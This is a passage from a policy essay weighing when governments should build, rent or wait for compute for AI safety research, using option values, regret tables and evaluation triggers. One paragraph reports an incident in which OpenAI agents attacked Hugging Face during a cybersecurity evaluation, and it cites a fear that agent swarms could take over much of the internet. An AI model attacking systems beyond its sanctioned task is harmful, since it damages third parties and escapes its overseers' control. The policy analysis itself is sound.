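Waiting is better than building now only if delay loses less than 27 percent of the research value. The assumed loss of half fits the two-year median if waiting for news and building the site take a year each. With Erdil's median, the same two years would lose only about 9 percent. Waiting would then gain 96 on average, about the same as preparing the site first, and both would be much better than building now.

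The site-first plan is more sensitive to the short forecast than its average suggests. Under the two-year median, a delay of about eight months corresponds to a loss of a fifth. A full year's delay in the chips would raise the loss to 29 percent and lower the average gain to 59, well below the gain from building now. A government that expects AI soon should therefore collect its evidence while builders prepare the site, and be ready to order chips before the builders finish.

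The best choice also depends on the probability that the need is real. Waiting is best if that probability is below about 14 percent, and preparing a site is best if it is between about 14 and 54 percent. Above about 54 percent, building now is better than preparing a site.

Renting falls behind only because of current prices. It would match the site-first plan at about $2.40 an hour, but renters paid $2.74 for H100s in mid-October. At the October 2025 price of $1.70, renting would have gained about 87 on average and been the best of the four choices. The example may also undervalue renting, because a provider with spare chips can deliver them in weeks, while even a government that builds now must wait for its machine. But a government that wanted thousands of chips at once might not find them at any advertised price.

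The benefit of flexibility also depends on how soon the evidence arrives, and nearly all of it disappears if that takes a year. If the government could learn today whether the need was real, it would build only when needed, and its average gain would be 100, or 30 more than building without knowing. If it prepared a site and learned after six months, having lost a tenth of the value, it would gain 83. After a full year, the gain would be 73, only 3 more than building now.

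This supports running a small rented pilot alongside the site. Renting a tenth of the cluster for six months would cost about 1.5. If the pilot gave the answer in six months instead of 12, it would be worth about 10.

### What should trigger the next stage

A government that prepares a site needs a rule for buying the chips. In *Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI governance, Winter and Bullock (2026) suggest "if-then commitments" for regulation, rules that take effect only when a stated condition is met. A parliament could do the same for spending by approving the money for the chips in advance and releasing it when the condition is met, without another budget debate.

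Evaluation results can serve as the trigger for a commitment, but the threshold has to allow for the lead time. Suppose officials want a cluster running before AI agents can complete hacking tasks that would take a human expert a month, or about 160 working hours. AISI found that the length of such tasks was doubling every 4.7 months. If a site is ready and delivery takes four months, the government should order chips when agents can complete tasks of about 90 hours. If there is no site and the lead time is two years, it should order them when agents can complete tasks of under five hours. The leading models in AISI's tests could already complete tasks of about 14 hours, so a government without a site has missed that trigger.

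Such rules would be easier to apply if all companies reported a measure in the same way. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed industry-wide limits based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A government could tie its own spending to the same measure. But better tools or further training can make a model more dangerous without making it better at predicting text, so officials would still need to test directly for hacking and other harmful skills.

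Any fixed number can go out of date. Winter and Bullock give the example of SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have covered only models costing more than $100 million to train. Within months of the legislature passing it in 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model from a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. The governor had vetoed the bill, but if it had become law, changing the figure would have required another law. An agency that reviewed the spending trigger every few months could correct it sooner.

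Incidents attract more attention than test scores. In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the attack as one of two reasons to slow AI development (Amodei, 2026). He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If that timeline is right, chips ordered after the first incident could still reach a prepared site in time, but a machine with a two-year lead time would arrive too late.

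The government also has to learn of the incident. Fist and colleagues point out that neither of the main US state laws on advanced AI, California's and New York's, would have required OpenAI to disclose the attack. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill introduced in July 2026, would require companies to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Without such a rule, a government might learn of a serious incident only if the victim noticed or an employee reported it.

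Queues for public compute are easier to observe because the government runs them. A long queue means that people want more hours, but not necessarily that their work is urgent. A more useful trigger would count only safety projects that reviewers had already approved. It could, for instance, release money when such projects had waited more than two months for a start date. This trigger could take effect before any dangerous model appeared, but it could also fail if researchers stopped applying because they expected to be refused.

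Prices should influence how the government supplies compute more than whether it does. In the example, renting is the better choice if rents are below about $2.40 an hour, and preparing a site is better if they are higher. Officials should use written quotes rather than advertised prices to make this comparison. A sharp rise in rents could mean that AI is advancing quickly and that the research has become more urgent, so officials should not treat high prices only as a reason to wait.

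None of these signals is sure to come in time. Fist and colleagues warn that an acceleration caused by automated research could happen quickly and "with limited warning", and that companies keep much of the relevant information to themselves. A government could act on whichever of several triggers came first, but this would produce more false alarms. In the example, buying the chips for 49 and never needing them would be a considerable loss, but a smaller one than losing most of a benefit worth 300. A few false alarms are therefore acceptable if other scientists can use the chips afterwards.

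### Being ready without deciding yet

Several proposals from 2026 would have governments and companies prepare for a decision they may never need to make. In Winter and Bullock's version, which they call "radical optionality", governments would avoid heavy regulation for now but quickly build the capacity to regulate well if it becomes necessary. Winter and Bullock assume that AI as important as the industrial revolution may arrive within ten years, that nobody knows what it will be like, that governments will have to oversee it in some way, and that building competent institutions takes years.

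Most of their specific proposals concern people and information. They want companies to report risks to governments, legal protection for whistleblowers, better security against theft, more government testing, and easier hiring of experts. In an article on the idea, Bullock (2026) of the Institute for Law & AI cites AISI, which has ten times the funding of its American counterpart, as an early success. These preparations fit real options theory well because they take a long time to put in place and keep their value better than chips do.

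The "radical" part is less convincing as a guide to buying compute. Winter and Bullock argue that governments should be willing to spend almost unlimited money on keeping their options open, since even a 5 percent chance of helping would justify the cost. That argument supports every precaution equally, so it cannot help an official choose between 1,000 chips and 20 more testers. It also undermines the case for flexibility, because when the stakes are that high, the money saved by committing in stages is trivial compared with the value lost to delay. If the research in the four-choice example were worth 3,000 instead of 300 when needed, building now would gain 1,420 on average and preparing a site only 1,153.

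They consider the objection that a government with new powers will look for reasons to use them, and answer that elected politicians should supervise the agencies. A large public cluster carries the same risk, because officials might turn it over to military or commercial projects if the expected safety work did not appear. The remaining problem, which a reader raised in a comment on Bullock's article, is that deciding when to use an option is harder than creating it.

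In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 AI company employees ask for a similar option to slow AI down. They write that society may need "the option to buy time" and that the tools to do so do not yet exist. They want the US government to support international work on those tools, but they do not ask for an immediate slowdown.

Amodei goes further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), proposing laws that would require risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies, and limits on how fast AI can improve itself. He still opposes a general pause. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic has postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. It will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the state of the art before using it for research on more capable ones.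 Parekh (2026) notes in *AI* that Amodei's proposed laws would require a much longer wait of 60 to 90 days.

These delays would only slightly reduce the loss from postponing public compute. Suppose companies now train a major new model every six months and a 90-day wait adds its full length to each cycle. A two-year median would become three years, and that loss would fall from 35 to 23 percent a year. The real effect would probably be smaller, because companies could do other research during the wait. A government could not build anything in six extra weeks.

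A waiting period creates a predictable window for outside tests if the company gives testers access. A cluster like the one CAIS runs for safety researchers can supply about 86,000 GPU-hours in 14 days and about 550,000 in 90 days. A tester who has to arrange the compute first could lose most of a 14-day window, so these rules would make a small reserved share of an existing machine more valuable. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, want companies to agree on limits to AI's intelligence and to have safeguards in place before each step beyond a limit. Their proposal would also make a reserved share more valuable, because someone outside the companies would have to check those safeguards each time.

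Fist and colleagues suggest another form of pacing. If automated AI research crossed an agreed danger threshold, the government would encourage companies to move chips and staff from that research to safety work or to serving customers. This could make more compute available to rent when a government most needed it. Their plan would also use public money to subsidize compute for companies' own safety teams. These teams already have access to the models, so the subsidies could produce results quickly, but the work would not be independent of the companies.

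Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all, and notes that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for restraint. A company can end a voluntary delay whenever it likes, so governments should not count on such delays for extra time. The disagreement about pausing is also narrower than it seems. Erdil thinks it is too early for a pause and Kokotajlo wants a substantial slowdown, but in Patel's account both believe that society needs a workable plan.

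### If the probabilities are only guesses

Nobody has measured the 50 percent chance that the need is real, and the forecasters' own probabilities have changed within months. A government can decide without probabilities by using minimax regret, the rule that the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951 and that Gan's regulator used. Regret here means the gain that a government misses by not making the best choice, and the rule picks the choice whose largest regret is smallest.

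In the example, the best choice gains 200 if the need is real and zero if it is not.

| Choice | Regret if the need is real | Regret if it is not | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Site first | 39 | 15 | 39 |
| Wait | 129 | 0 | 129 |
| Rent | 39 | 30 | 39 |

Preparing a site first and renting tie for the lowest maximum regret. If a year's delay reduces the research value by 29 percent instead of 20 percent, the maximum regret for preparing a site first rises to 67 and renting becomes the best choice. Waiting has by far the highest maximum regret in both cases.

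The rule has a serious weakness, because it leaves out probabilities even when officials know something about them. Officials who followed it would prepare a site or rent even if the chance of a real need were only 5 percent, when both plans would lose money on average. The result also depends on which scenarios officials include. Including one in which research was worth 3,000 would favour building or renting at once, however unlikely that scenario was.

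The two switching values, 14 and 54 percent, are more useful because officials only have to judge whether the chance of a real need is below both, between them or above both.

Fist and colleagues approach the same problem less formally. They recommend measures that cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated AI research and its dangers prove unlikely. The measures should also target serious and irreversible harm, and should not slow the spread of existing AI, penalise cautious companies or countries, or create a regulator that someone could easily misuse. A GPU cluster that other scientists can share meets the first test more easily than a secure facility for one company's unreleased models.

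### When waiting for evidence becomes never deciding

A government can keep postponing the decision until it no longer matters, because waiting another year can look reasonable each time. Chips will soon be cheaper, the next evaluation will be better, and forecasters will have more data. Winter and Bullock argue that governments will probably be too late if they start building capacity only once the risks are unmistakable. They compare AI with solar power, whose growth the International Energy Agency underestimated for more than a decade by repeatedly predicting that it would level off.

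Waiting can stop being the right choice as models improve. Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about dangerous behaviour from such weak models. He now calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well. On this view, a large safety cluster that might have produced little in 2023 could produce a great deal today with the same computing power. Other researchers may think he undervalues early work, but he states what changed his answer. A government that waits should likewise state what would change its decision.

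The threshold formula can be used to estimate when a government should commit. If a government accepts Erdil's forecast and has a project whose benefits are twice its cost, it should wait until the ratio of benefits to cost reaches 3.8. That takes about two years if hardware costs keep falling at 30 percent a year and AI does not arrive first. The chance that AI does arrive first is only about 10 percent under Erdil's forecast, but about even if the two-year median is right.

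A government could write that date into its decision to wait and state what evidence would move it earlier. If officials then want to wait longer, they should have to show which assumption was wrong because, for example, chip prices rose or the research became less valuable. A stricter rule would release the money automatically unless a minister published reasons to stop it. Automatic release would make an unnecessary purchase more likely, so it suits a reserved share of an existing machine or a short rental better than a new supercomputer.
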